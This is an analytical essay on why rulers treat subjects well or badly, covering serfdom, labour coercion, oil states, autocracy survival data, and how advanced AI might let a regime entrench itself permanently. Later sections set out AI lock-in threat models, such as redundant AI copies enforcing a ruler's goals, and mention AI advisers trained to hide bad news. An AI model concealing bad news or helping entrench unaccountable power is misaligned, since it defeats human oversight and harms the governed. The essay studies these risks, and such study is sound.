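In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain why rulers might give up power to people they fear. Ordinary people can usually organise a revolt only during a crisis, such as a lost war or a recession. Rulers can promise them money then, but have no reason to keep paying once the danger passes. Giving people the vote makes the promise more believable, because the vote is harder to take back.

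Suppose, using invented numbers, that rulers pay their subjects 10 in any year when revolt is possible and nothing in other years, and that the subjects expect a successful revolution to be worth 4 a year. If revolt is possible one year in five, the payments average only 2 a year, so the subjects will revolt unless they get something more lasting, such as a share of power. If revolt is possible every second year, the payments average 5, and the rulers can keep the peace without sharing power. The theory therefore makes the odd prediction that people who can threaten their rulers often may get fewer political rights than people who can do so only occasionally.

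Britain fits the main argument. Farm workers rioted across the southern countryside in 1830, and Parliament extended the vote two years later, though most men still could not vote. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution* (2015) that places close to the riots were more likely to elect supporters of reform.

Russia fits Acemoglu and Robinson's explanation less well. Tsar Alexander II told nobles in 1856 that it would be better to abolish serfdom from above than to wait for it to be abolished from below. Paul Castañeda Dower and colleagues found that peasants got less representation in the new local assemblies in areas where they had rebelled more often. This matches the explanation's counterintuitive prediction, but the researchers also found that later spending on peasants did not follow the pattern the explanation requires.

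Olson doubted that oppressed people usually threaten their rulers. Each rebel risks his life, while millions of others would share the benefits of his success, so most people have good reason not to rebel. When people do rebel, the ruler can massacre them instead of making concessions, especially if he doesn't need them alive.

### Does valuable labour protect people?

A ruler who profits from people's work has a reason to keep them alive and healthy, but also to stop them from working for anyone else. *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) models an employer who can spend money on "guns", meaning anything that makes it worse for a worker to refuse the job, such as guards, confiscated papers or courts that favour employers. Guns let the employer offer the worker less, because the worker has more to lose by leaving.

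Employers gain most from coercion when they want people to work hard. Suppose an employer can't watch a worker all day, so he pays a bonus of 10 whenever the harvest succeeds. Hiring guards costs 4 and lets him reduce the bonus to 4. If the harvest succeeds half the time, the guards save him an average of 3 in bonuses, which is less than they cost. If the work is valuable enough that he wants a success rate of 90 percent, they save him 5.4, so he hires them. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, coerced workers are therefore worse off with a more productive employer, whereas free workers usually benefit from one. Coercion makes people work harder, but it always harms workers more than it benefits employers.

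Better alternatives have the opposite effect. A worker with somewhere good to go is harder to keep and works less hard under pressure, so coercing him is less profitable. United Fruit, for example, built schools for its workers, who could leave to pick coffee. Employers with enough political power can remove such alternatives. *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages* (Dippel, Greif and Trefler) models how sugar planters in the British West Indies could do this after slavery ended in 1838, by lobbying governments to evict and imprison people who farmed small plots without permission.

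These two effects help explain why a shortage of workers freed some people and enslaved others. After the Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population, serfs in the west could find better work in towns or on other estates, and serfdom declined. In Eastern Europe, where population also fell, lords tightened their control over peasants. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, scarcity increases coercion when it raises the value of workers' output more than it improves their options elsewhere. They suggest that this happened in Eastern Europe, where the fall in population did more to raise the price of grain than to improve peasants' alternatives.

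South African gold mines needed hundreds of thousands of Black workers in the twentieth century, but the economist Francis Wilson found that these miners' real wages were no higher in 1969 than in 1911. The mines recruited jointly to avoid competing for workers, and the law stopped Black people from owning land in most of the country and from moving freely to its cities. The miners' labour was extremely valuable, but they had little chance to sell it to anyone else.

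### What did Russia gain by freeing its serfs?

Russian serfs were very valuable to their landlords. Markevich and Zhuravskaya (2015) describe in *Economic Effects of the Abolition of Serfdom* how a 1649 law made it a crime for peasants to leave their estates. Nobles could buy, sell or lease serfs, who made up 43 percent of the rural population of European Russia in 1858. Some serfs had to work in the landlord's fields, while others farmed their own plots and paid him in goods or cash. The state told landlords to maintain a minimum standard of living for their serfs, but enforced this only occasionally.

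Landlords could also raise their demands whenever serfs produced more. Suppose a family grows 100 sacks of grain and owes 40. If it works harder and grows 120, the landlord can demand 60, leaving the family with the same 60 as before. Economists call this the ratchet effect. A landlord might have gained from promising not to raise his demands, but no serf could hold him to it.

The government freed the serfs in 1861 and fixed what they still owed. Markevich and Zhuravskaya (2018), in *The Economic Effects of the Abolition of Serfdom*, compared provinces that had many serfs with provinces where most peasants were already legally free. In simplified form, their model is

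outcome = *b* × share of serfs (after 1861 only) + province and year effects + regional trends

The researchers found that provinces with many serfs improved faster than the others after serfdom was abolished in 1861 but not before, as we would expect if abolition helped. *This land is my land* (2018), a summary from the American Economic Association, reports that abolition raised Russia's output by 17.7 percent in the second half of the nineteenth century, and that people born to former serf families after emancipation were on average 0.78 centimetres taller than they would have been under serfdom.

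About three-quarters of the effect of emancipation came within ten years, too fast for better schools to explain it, which suggests that people responded to being able to keep what they grew. The land reform that followed cancelled almost half of the gain. Under that reform, many villages owned land jointly and could redistribute it, so a family that improved its plot might lose it.

The earlier draft of the study has further evidence that the ratchet effect was to blame. Freedom raised productivity less on estates where landlords and peasants quickly agreed in writing after 1861 on what the peasants owed. They probably agreed quickly because dues there had been stable for years. Other reforms of the 1860s could still account for part of the national gain, but only if they helped former serfs more than other peasants.

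Serfdom made Russia poorer, but it lasted for two centuries because landlords got most of the benefits while serfs suffered most of the harm.

### What happened to people whose land was worth more than their labour?

Olson observed that hunter-gatherers had little reason to keep slaves, because a captive could not produce enough to support his guards. Low productivity can protect people from slavery, but it doesn't stop a stronger group from wanting their land.

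Europeans around the Great Lakes once needed Native Americans for furs and as military allies. Richard White's *The Middle Ground* (1991) describes how French and British officials therefore gave Native nations gifts and settled disputes with them. This changed after the War of 1812, when Britain abandoned its Native allies there. American settlers wanted farmland, and they didn't need Native people to work it because they could do so themselves or, in the South, with enslaved labour.

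Congress passed the Indian Removal Act in 1830, by only 102 votes to 97 in the House of Representatives. Over the next decade the United States expelled roughly 80,000 people from their homes east of the Mississippi. About 16,000 of them were Cherokee, and by a common estimate 4,000 of these died in camps or on the journey. In California, the Native population fell from perhaps 150,000 in 1846 to 30,000 in 1873. Disease and hunger killed many, but the historian Benjamin Madley counts about 9,500 to 16,000 killings by settlers, militias and soldiers.

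The McGuire–Olson model leaves out the danger that a ruler will drive his subjects out, because it assumes they are his only source of income. With *A* = 2, he makes a profit of 0.0625 from them. If their land would bring him 5 without them, he gains by driving them out, and 0.125 is no longer the lowest income they can expect.

All three theories fit the removals. Settlers produced more for the market, many of them could vote while very few Native people could, and Native nations had lost the ally that had made them dangerous. Because these causes were all present at the same time, we can't tell from this case which mattered most. The vote was close, and some politicians opposed removal even though the victims could do nothing for them.

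Colonists' need for workers did not always protect Native people. In Mexico and Peru, Spain forced them to farm and mine silver, and their descendants still make up much of the population. But on the island of Hispaniola, Spaniards wanted the Taíno people to mine gold, and the work helped destroy them. The Taíno population fell from at least tens of thousands, and perhaps several hundred thousand, in 1492 to only a few hundred by the 1540s. Epidemics also contributed to the collapse. The colonists replaced the Taíno with enslaved Africans, and employers who can easily replace workers have less reason to keep them alive.

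### Does oil keep dictators in power?

A government with enough oil can pay its soldiers and officials without taxing anyone. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), by the political scientist Michael Ross, found that among 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic. Ross suggested that oil money lets rulers keep taxes low, buy support and pay for repression. His book *The Oil Curse* (2012) reported that oil states were about 50 percent more likely than others to have autocratic governments.

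Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that oil-rich countries may have been less democratic for other reasons. Saudi Arabia, for example, was a monarchy before anyone found oil there. They followed each country over time, using data going back as far as 1800, and found that countries did not become more autocratic as they relied more on oil and minerals. In some of their tests, countries became more democratic.

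Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the history before the 1970s is misleading, because foreign companies kept much of the profit until many governments took over their countries' oil industries in that decade. They used Haber and Menaldo's data and found that oil made a transition to democracy less likely after the takeovers. Ross was defending his own theory, and the later period contains fewer transitions to study, but the explanation is sensible because oil can't help a ruler who doesn't receive the money. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and remained one. Oil probably helps existing autocrats survive more than it creates new ones.

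### Why do Gulf citizens and migrants fare so differently?

Not all surviving autocrats treat people badly. Citizens of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates pay no personal income tax, and the state provides free schooling, cheap or free medical care and many well-paid jobs, even though it could export oil and gas without citizens' labour. Equatorial Guinea's ruler, Teodoro Obiang, also received a lot of oil money after the 1990s, and by 2008 income per person there was similar to that of some European countries. Yet a household survey in 2006 found that about three-quarters of the population was poor. The McGuire–Olson model predicts Obiang's behaviour much better than that of Qatar's rulers.

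Qatar has more oil and gas money per citizen, so generosity costs its ruler less. Gulf rulers also had political reasons to treat their subjects well. Kuwait's ruling family created an elected parliament soon after independence in 1961, when Iraq claimed the country and the family wanted its people's support. Fear of revolt during the Arab uprisings of 2011 led Saudi Arabia's king to announce about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and benefits. In the same few weeks, it also led him to send troops to Bahrain as its government crushed mass protests. Some rulers may also care about citizens they regard as relatives or fellow believers, a motive that all three theories leave out.

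The citizens' position is comfortable but insecure. Kuwait's emir suspended parliament in 2024, and his government has since stripped tens of thousands of people of their citizenship and, with it, their right to many state benefits.

Migrants do most of the work in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, where they make up nearly nine-tenths of the population. Many come because they can earn several times what they could at home. But under the sponsorship system known as *kafala*, a worker's right to stay depends on one employer, and for decades most workers needed that employer's permission to change jobs. Some employers also confiscated passports or withheld wages. Migrants fare much worse than citizens, even though the state depends far more on migrants' labour.

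In 2011 the United Arab Emirates let migrants change employers without permission once their contracts ended. *Monopsony Power in Migrant Labor Markets* (Suresh Naidu, Yaw Nyarko and Shing-Yi Wang, 2016) found that the change raised earnings by about 10 percent for workers whose contracts were ending, and that fewer of them left the country. But employers also wanted fewer new migrants and paid them less, which left people who had not yet arrived worse off.

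## What ended concentrated power in the past, and could it last longer?

Most autocracies have fallen within a generation, which has limited the harm each could do. Rulers usually lost power to their own colleagues, and less often to crowds or foreign armies. Even when a regime survived its ruler, his successor sometimes governed very differently. AI might protect a regime against all of these dangers, though nobody knows whether it could do so for centuries.

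### How long have autocracies lasted?

*New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) records 280 autocratic regimes that held power between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. It counts a new regime when a different kind of group starts choosing leaders and policies. For example, Iran was a dictatorship before and after 1979, but clerics replaced the shah and his advisers, so the revolution ended one regime and began another.

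By this definition the median regime lasted 14 years. The median was only 8 years for military regimes, in which officers rule together, and for personalist regimes, in which one man decides almost everything. Countries stayed autocratic for longer, with a median of 23 or 28 years depending on the data set, because more than half of the regimes that fell were replaced by another autocracy.

About 13 percent of military regimes collapsed in a typical year, but only about 2 percent of monarchies. (The second figure comes from just 12 collapses.) If a regime has the same chance *h* of collapsing every year, then

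chance of surviving *T* years = (1 − *h*)^*T*

A regime with a 2 percent risk of collapse each year has an even chance of lasting 34 years and about one chance in 600 million of lasting a thousand. Cutting that risk by three-quarters, to 0.5 percent, would give it an even chance of lasting only 138 years. For an even chance of lasting a thousand years, it would have to cut the yearly risk to about 0.07 percent.

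Regimes that came out of violent social revolutions have been unusually durable. Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way found in *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2022) that these regimes lasted nearly three times as long on average as other autocracies. About 71 percent survived for at least thirty years, compared with 19 percent of the rest. Levitsky and Way argue that revolutionaries attack powerful interests at home and abroad, which usually leads to war. Some lose and disappear quickly, as the Khmer Rouge did. The winners emerge from the war with a united leadership and a loyal army, having destroyed the churches, landowners and rival parties that might have organised against them.

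This is discouraging because Stalin and Mao both led revolutionary regimes, and the violence that killed so many people may also have made those regimes hard to remove. But Levitsky and Way argue that the unity fades as the generation that fought the war dies.

### How did autocrats lose power?

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik counted 303 autocrats who lost power between 1946 and 2008 in ways their regimes' rules did not provide for. He excluded leaders who died naturally, lost an election or stepped down on schedule.

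| What removed the leader | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A coup by insiders, such as army officers | 205 | 68% |
| A popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Coups have become rarer and popular revolts more common, according to Kendall-Taylor and Frantz in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*. They suggest this is partly because Western foreign policy changed after the Cold War.

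Foreign armies removed few autocrats, but they ended some of the worst regimes, which nobody inside those countries had come close to overthrowing. The Allies defeated Nazi Germany and imperial Japan, and Vietnam drove the Khmer Rouge from power in 1979.

How a regime ended was closely related to what came next. Geddes and colleagues found that fewer than one in five regimes that fell to force gave way to democracy, compared with nearly three-quarters of those that lost an election or changed their own rules. They didn't control for other differences between these countries, so force itself may not explain the gap. More than 80 percent of personalist regimes fell to force. Their leaders had good reason to hold on to power, since 69 percent of them were exiled, imprisoned or killed after losing it, compared with 37 percent of leaders of dominant-party regimes.

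### What happens when a dictator dies?

Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. The regime was still intact a year later in 87 percent of cases, compared with 43 percent after other exits such as coups and civil wars, according to ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns*. Even personalist regimes survive the leader's death about 80 percent of the time, a researcher told Meduza in *A very grim portrait* (2023).

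Part of this difference is unsurprising, because a coup is often an attempt to end the regime. A ruler who dies in office has also usually dealt with his rivals already, and the officials around him have good jobs to protect.

A regime may stay in power but greatly change how it treats people. Soviet camps and labour colonies held about 2.5 million people when Stalin died in March 1953. Within a month his successors announced an amnesty that freed about 1.2 million, though most political prisoners had to wait longer. Nikita Khrushchev kept the one-party state but killed far fewer people than Stalin had. After Mao died in 1976, Deng Xiaoping let families farm for themselves again, and China's grain harvest grew by about a third between 1978 and 1984. Communist parties stayed in power in both countries through these changes, so data on how long regimes last don't show these improvements.

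The earlier formula for total loss, *N* × *s* × *T*, shows how much a ruler's death can matter. Take a country of 200 million people whose ruler destroys 10 percent of everyone's welfare each year. If he dies after 25 years and his successor destroys only 2 percent a year for the next 25, the total loss is 600 million good years of life. If the first ruler had lived for all fifty years, it would have been 1 billion. (The numbers are invented.)

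Succession can also make things worse. Lenin's death in 1924 opened the way for Stalin, and North Korea's famine began soon after Kim Jong Il succeeded his father in 1994. But almost any successor to an exceptionally brutal ruler is likely to be milder.

### How did companies and empires lose power?

Companies that governed territory usually lost it to the state that had given them their powers. The Dutch government took over its bankrupt East India Company in 1796 and let the charter lapse at the end of 1799. Britain's Parliament ended the English company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and with China in 1833. In 1858, after a huge rebellion in India, Parliament transferred the company's territories to the Crown. Both companies had lasted far longer than a typical autocracy.

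Ordinary monopolies have been easier to end, because courts can break them up and customers can switch to rivals or new products. Western Union, for example, dominated the American telegraph business, but the telephone eventually made that dominance much less valuable.

Dominant powers more often ran out of money or lost the will to fight. Britain came out of the Second World War deeply in debt and left India in 1947. Nine years later it invaded Egypt to regain control of the Suez Canal, and the United States forced it to withdraw by refusing to support the pound. In 1989 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, chose not to send troops to save the communist governments of Eastern Europe.

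In most of these cases, an outside power such as a parliament, a court or a rival state was strong enough to put pressure on the company or empire. A regime that controlled the whole world would face no such outside power.

### Were totalitarian states bound to fall?

The economist Bryan Caplan's chapter *The totalitarian threat*, in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), argues that totalitarian states were short-lived mostly by luck rather than by nature. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home, and his generals wanted a less aggressive foreign policy, so he could probably have ruled for life if he had started fewer wars. Stalin and Mao did rule until they died. Their power was secure even while millions of people starved, and reform came later, when conditions were better.

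Caplan believes these regimes' main problem was succession. Each new leader had to be as committed as the last, and one reformer at the top could undo the system. The Soviet Union might have survived if the Politburo had considered only hardliners in 1985, when it chose Gorbachev.

Future leaders lost their commitment partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. Senior officials were the most likely to travel abroad. Boris Yeltsin, who would become Russia's first president, visited a Texas supermarket in 1989 and later wrote that the full shelves had made him despair for the Soviet people. A regime can prevent such comparisons by closing its borders, but then it can't borrow foreign ideas, and its rivals may eventually become strong enough to overthrow it.

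A totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma. Its officials would have no freer country to envy, and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. A few totalitarian states that divided the world between them would be nearly as safe. Technology could also help totalitarian regimes last. Caplan worried about brain scans or genetic tests that could expose secret doubters inside the party, and about medicine that could keep a dictator alive indefinitely. He thought better surveillance of the public would make little difference, because these regimes were already good at suppressing dissent.

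It is hard to say how much outside comparison mattered. Soviet leaders knew about Western prosperity for decades before they tried serious reform, and they also faced falling oil prices and the cost of the arms race. Caplan himself counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one observation, because the events were so closely connected.

### What does Caplan's 5 percent rest on?

Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last at least a thousand more. He also estimated how likely this would be under particular conditions.

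| If this happens | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| The number of independent countries doesn't fall | 0.1% |
| Personality genes become cheap to test, and parents stay free to choose | 3% |
| The same tests exist, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

The first and last rows account for most of the 5 percent. If we ignore cases in which the number of countries falls but stays above one, and call the chance of a single world state *p*, then

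5% = 25% × *p* + 0.1% × (1 − *p*)

which gives a *p* of about 20 percent. Caplan's numbers therefore imply at most roughly a one-in-five chance of a single world state within a thousand years. The cases left out would add some risk of their own, so the implied chance could be lower.

Caplan admits that these numbers involve guesswork and says he gives them to make disagreements clearer. None comes from a statistical model. He also gave little weight to AI. Nick Bostrom, an editor of the book, had suggested to him that a breakthrough in AI might let one country subjugate the rest. Caplan thought this highly implausible because modern communications would stop any country from keeping such a breakthrough to itself for long. Readers who disagree with him about that probably have reason to put the risk above 5 percent.

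80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* estimates the risk at below 1 percent over roughly the next century. Caplan's 5 percent covers ten centuries, which is about 0.5 percent per century if spread evenly, so the two estimates are closer than they look.

### How could AI keep a regime in power?

AI might remove each of the old causes of collapse. If one state had far more advanced AI than its rivals, it could defeat them or frighten them into giving up, and then watch for anyone who tried to catch up.

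At home, a ruler using AI would no longer depend on people who might turn against him. About 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on 9 October 1989, and the East German security forces did not open fire. Robots and autonomous weapons would fire if told to, and a ruler who had them would need fewer generals, the people best placed to lead a coup. AI could also read everyone's messages, a job that took the Stasi tens of thousands of staff.

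Succession is the hardest problem, and *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the most detailed account of how it might be solved. They assume that developers learn how to make AI systems reliably pursue assigned goals. A ruler could then put such systems in charge of the army, the police and the courts, with instructions to preserve his regime. The systems would not age, and engineers could keep copies in many places, compare them regularly and repair any that had changed. If later versions were unsure what their instructions meant in a new situation, they could restart an original copy and ask it.

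Keeping several copies of a system can greatly reduce the risk of corruption. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each copy independently has a 1 percent chance of becoming corrupted in a year, and that the system always follows the majority and repairs the rest. With three copies, the chance that a majority goes wrong in the same year is about 0.03 percent. With five, it is about 0.001 percent, far below the 0.07 percent annual risk that would give a regime an even chance of lasting a thousand years. Finnveden and his colleagues conclude that an institution of this kind could last for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and defend it.

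In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill adds that rulers might live indefinitely, or choose the values of the people and AI systems that come after them. Past revolutionaries had only schools and propaganda to pass on their values, and their children often grew up to believe something else.

### Does surveillance already prevent protest?

China offers some early evidence on part of this question. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman collected records of about 9,000 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020, along with nearly 3 million government contracts. Local governments bought more facial-recognition technology in the three months after unrest in their area.

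It is harder to tell whether the technology worked. Places with more cameras may have more protests because officials buy cameras where people protest. Beraja and his colleagues addressed this problem by using the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest. The same weather produced less unrest in places that had already bought a lot of facial recognition. This suggests that the cameras discouraged protest, although the researchers say they can't estimate the effect directly. The companies that won these contracts then produced more new software, including for private customers, so repression and innovation may support each other.

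Surveillance can also change how a government treats people who never protest. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), the political scientist Xu Xu compared Chinese counties before and after they installed digital surveillance systems. Arrests of political activists rose and spending on public services fell. Xu argues that once a government can identify its opponents, it only needs to arrest a few people instead of keeping everyone fairly content.

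In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities protested against strict Covid rules. Police later used phone data to trace some of them, but the government dropped most of the rules within weeks. It was already under pressure from the economy and rising infections, so the protests may not have been decisive. But they show that the surveillance of the time could not stop crowds from forming. More capable AI might let a government detect a protest while people are still planning it.

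### Could anyone freeze a regime for good?

People who doubt that lock-in is possible often point out that values drift. Every past regime had to pass its beliefs to new officials, who understood them differently. An AI system might avoid this drift, but even a fixed goal needs interpretation. For example, an instruction to keep the party in power does not specify who belongs to the party after it has split, or after its members have uploaded their minds to computers.

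A system that never changed its methods would also be predictable, and people could eventually learn how to get around it. If it rewrote itself to stay ahead of them, its goals might change along the way. Supporters of the lock-in argument reply that people under constant watch might have no chance to experiment, and that a system could learn new tactics while keeping its old goals, much as a chess program improves while its goal remains checkmate. But a chess program's goal is simple and its world never changes, so the comparison doesn't prove much about governing a planet.

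If the designers left a flaw in the original system, every backup copy would contain it, so comparing the copies wouldn't reveal it. Totalitarian states have also been bad at noticing disasters because officials were afraid to report them, as during the Great Leap Forward. AI advisers need not fear punishment, but a ruler who rewarded agreeable answers could train them to hide bad news too.

A small group of rulers might also fall out before making their power permanent. Stalin's heirs arrested Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, within four months of Stalin's death and had him shot that December. AI would raise the stakes, since whoever gained control of its instructions could shut out the others for good. The rulers might avoid this by having AI systems enforce a power-sharing agreement, but they would have to trust one another long enough to set it up. 80,000 Hours guesses that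 a dictator who tried to entrench himself permanently would succeed only about 5 percent of the time, even if it were technically possible, partly because the rest of the world would resist.

A ruler who succeeded would still have to decide whether anyone could change the system's instructions. If he kept that power for himself, a rival could steal it or force him to use it. If he made the instructions impossible to change, he would be safer from a coup, but no one could correct a mistake.

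## Would rulers with advanced AI treat people as past rulers did?

If a ruler could never lose power, everyone else's welfare would depend on how he chose to use that power. In a written debate in 2026, two people who write about AI safety disagreed about how such a ruler would treat people. The pessimist argued that subjects have usually fared worse the more absolute their ruler's power was, whatever his other circumstances. The optimist argued that past rulers were cruel mainly because they were afraid, short of resources or badly informed. On this view, a ruler with an obedient superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people in nearly every field, would have none of those problems.

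The optimist's uncertain personal guess is a 90 to 99 percent chance of a good or very good outcome and a 1 to 10 percent chance of a very bad one. These odds apply to a ruler whose power is completely secure, and he thinks the period before then could be rough. Neither writer wants such a ruler. Both would prefer that nobody build superintelligent AI for now, or that it follow human morality instead of one person's orders.

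### Were past rulers cruel for practical reasons?

Leopold II treated Belgians well and the Congolese horribly. Pessimists attribute the difference to his unchecked power in the Congo, but greed explains it about as well, since he wanted Congolese rubber and had nothing similar to gain by terrorising Belgians. Greed and unchecked power have usually gone together in history, which makes their effects hard to separate. Qatari citizens have little power over their ruler but live comfortably, which suggests that absolute power doesn't always lead to bad treatment.

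The optimist thinks that incompetence and ignorance caused far more deaths under dictators than malice did. One of his examples is the Soviet province of Ryazan, where the party chief, Alexei Larionov, promised in 1959 to triple meat production within a year. His officials met the target by slaughtering dairy cows and breeding animals and by buying livestock from other provinces. Production collapsed the following year, and Larionov killed himself. Nikita Khrushchev, who had praised the scheme, wanted more meat, so an honest adviser would have helped him.

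Other disasters fit badly with the optimist's claim that, in every historical case he has come across, people inflicted suffering mainly for practical reasons. Nazi Germany was short of workers during the war, yet it murdered millions of Jews, many of whom could have worked, and used trains and guards to do it. Stalin and Mao kept taking grain after learning that people were starving. Better information and more wealth would probably have prevented some of the twentieth century's worst disasters, but they would not have changed what these rulers wanted.

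A ruler with a strong ideology might also do harm while trying to help. He could force gay people into "conversion therapy", for example, or try to remake human nature, as Soviet leaders hoped to. Wealth and security would make such projects easier to carry out.

### What if a ruler no longer needed workers?

A ruler whose machines did all the work would have no reason to enslave anyone. Russian landlords would have gained nothing by tying serfs to estates that robots could farm. But the ruler would also have no selfish reason to keep people healthy or teach them to read.

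Two essays on AI argue that this selfish reason has greatly helped ordinary people. *The benevolence of the butcher* argues that market economies spread wealth because making other people well off was the best way to get rich. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* argues that modern democracies redistribute money partly because national power depends on a strong economy, which needs an educated and fairly independent workforce.

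Rich countries support pensioners and disabled people who produce little for the market, so the need for labour isn't the only thing that protects people. But pensioners can vote, and most younger voters have parents and expect to grow old themselves. This support is better evidence of how voters look after one another than of what a ruler would do for people whose votes he didn't need.

People might also keep earning something even if AI were better at every job, because they could do the tasks where its advantage was smallest. But they might not earn enough to live on. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still pull carts, but their work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them. Unlike horses, people can own property and organise politically, so their future depends on whether they keep those rights.

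If people's labour lost its value to rulers, those whom rulers had exploited for it would benefit, but those whose labour had protected them would be in danger. This change would probably be bad for most citizens of today's democracies, who already have the right to refuse a job.

### What if a ruler no longer feared revolt?

The optimist's case is stronger here. Governments have often begun mass killings when they felt threatened, and most personalist dictators who lost power ended up exiled, imprisoned or dead. A ruler with a loyal robot army would have much less reason to kill potential rivals.

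However, fear has also forced rulers to be generous, as when Saudi Arabia announced huge benefits during the Arab uprisings. A ruler with nothing to fear could end the purges but also cancel the benefits. Which change would matter more to people depends on how they live now. Someone in a labour camp could hardly be worse off if the regime relaxed, while a citizen with a pension and a public hospital would have more to lose.

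A ruler might also feel threatened even when he was safe. Stalin had defeated his organised opponents long before he began the Great Purge. A ruler with AI could suspect that its engineers had secretly designed it to serve somebody else, and he might not be able to check. And before his power was secure, there would be a period when he already had weapons that could do enormous harm but rivals could still stop him.

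### How little generosity would people need?

If neither fear nor self-interest makes a ruler look after people, they depend on his generosity. The optimist thinks even slight generosity would be enough, because an AI economy could be so large.

In the earlier tax example, a selfish ruler's subjects kept 12.5 units of income between them while their work was valuable, and only 0.125 after their productivity fell tenfold. Now suppose the ruler also gives them a share *g* of his own income, *W*:

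subjects' income = 0.125 + *g* × *W*

If the ruler receives 10,000 from AI and gives away 0.1 percent of it, his subjects receive 10 and end up with 10.125, about four-fifths of their old income. Giving away about 0.12 percent would restore that income, and giving away 1 percent would multiply it by eight.

The table shows how much this depends on the ruler's wealth.

| Ruler's income | Gift needed to restore subjects' old income | Subjects' income if he gives 0.1 percent |
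|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.4% | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.2% | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.12% | 10.1 |
| 100,000 | 0.012% | 100.1 |

With an income of 100, about what the selfish ruler earned from his oil field, he would have to be unusually generous. With an income of 100,000, almost any concern for his subjects would do. (The incomes are invented, and nobody knows how rich such a ruler would be.)

Powerful people give this much today. Rich countries spent about 0.33 percent of their national income on foreign aid in 2024, although the people who receive it can't vote in those countries. Most of the 400 richest Americans have given away less than 5 percent of their fortunes, according to *Forbes*, but even 1 percent would be more than enough in this example.

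Neither comparison is perfect. Governments use aid partly to win influence abroad, and rich donors gain praise and tax relief. Much of the donors' money goes to universities, museums and hospitals in their own countries, not to the people who need it most. Gifts can also stop suddenly. The United States closed its main foreign aid agency, USAID, in 2025, and people who had relied on its clinics had no way to keep the aid going.

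### What could stop a rich ruler from being generous?

The calculation leaves out the cost of letting people stay where they are. Suppose the land and water they use would bring the ruler 500 a year if he built power stations and data centres there. Letting them stay and giving them 10 would cost him 510, or about 5 percent of his income. A ruler willing to give up only 0.1 percent would move them somewhere cheaper and might still think of himself as generous. When the United States expelled Native Americans, it promised them new land and yearly payments, and thousands died on the journey there.

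The first factories and power plants would have to be on Earth, where everyone lives. The optimist expects land to matter less once machines can use the resources of other planets, but a ruler in a hurry might not wait for that.

A generous ruler also might not give to us. If he could create new beings who adored him and never complained, he might prefer their company and spend his money on them. Or he could help some groups and ignore others. The total gift in the example could stay at 10 even if half the population received nothing.

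Other rulers would enjoy dominating people. Wealth doesn't satisfy this desire, because factories can't produce obedience and admiration the way they produce food. The optimist answers that most people would rather be loved than feared, and that the easiest way to earn love is to make people's lives go well. But a ruler with advanced technology might instead alter people's minds so that they admired him.

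Cruelty doesn't have to be expensive to outweigh a lot of generosity. Suppose a ruler makes 99 percent of 8 billion people 10 percent better off, a gain equal to about 790 million good years of life every year. He torments the other 1 percent, 80 million people, so badly that each year of their suffering cancels out ten good years of somebody else's life. That is a loss of 800 million, slightly more than the whole gain. (These numbers are invented too, and people disagree about whether anyone can add up happiness and suffering in this way.)

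### Would several powerful owners be better than one?

Competition between rulers has often helped ordinary people. Medieval cities tried to attract merchants and skilled workers, and governments that wanted large armies needed healthy recruits. Competition would stop helping ordinary people if they added nothing to a ruler's strength. Pessimists expect that rulers who spent money on them would then lose to rivals who didn't.

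Competition between rulers would threaten people's homes, air and water much more than it would threaten a small allowance. A ruler who gave away 0.1 percent of his wealth every year would be only about 10 percent behind an otherwise identical rival after a century (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905). He could easily afford that unless the contest was extremely close. But if protecting people's homes, air and water slowed the growth of his wealth from 30 percent a year to 25 percent, he would have less than half of his rival's wealth after twenty years.

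The optimist thinks intense competition would end quickly, either in victory for one rival or in a stable agreement. He also fears that competition would make the rulers more vicious while it lasted. For both reasons, he prefers one secure ruler to several who threaten each other.

He thinks it would be riskier still to give everyone AI that could invent new weapons or build more powerful AI. With millions of such systems, people would need a defence against every weapon any owner might create. Preventing disaster might require constant surveillance of everyone, which would again concentrate power in whoever ran it.

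The pessimist replies that defences would improve along with weapons. If someone made a virus in a basement, other people's AI could help find a cure, and police drones could shoot down an assassin's drone. He also argues that spreading power has worked well before, and claims that India's famines stopped immediately at independence. Famines there had become rare decades earlier, apart from the terrible one in Bengal, so the example is weaker evidence than he thinks.

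His argument about defence depends on a good deal of luck. A cure that takes a month to develop and distribute may come too late for many people who catch the virus in the first week. But the optimist's alternative also depends on luck, because the one person in charge has to be decent.

### Who would end up in charge?

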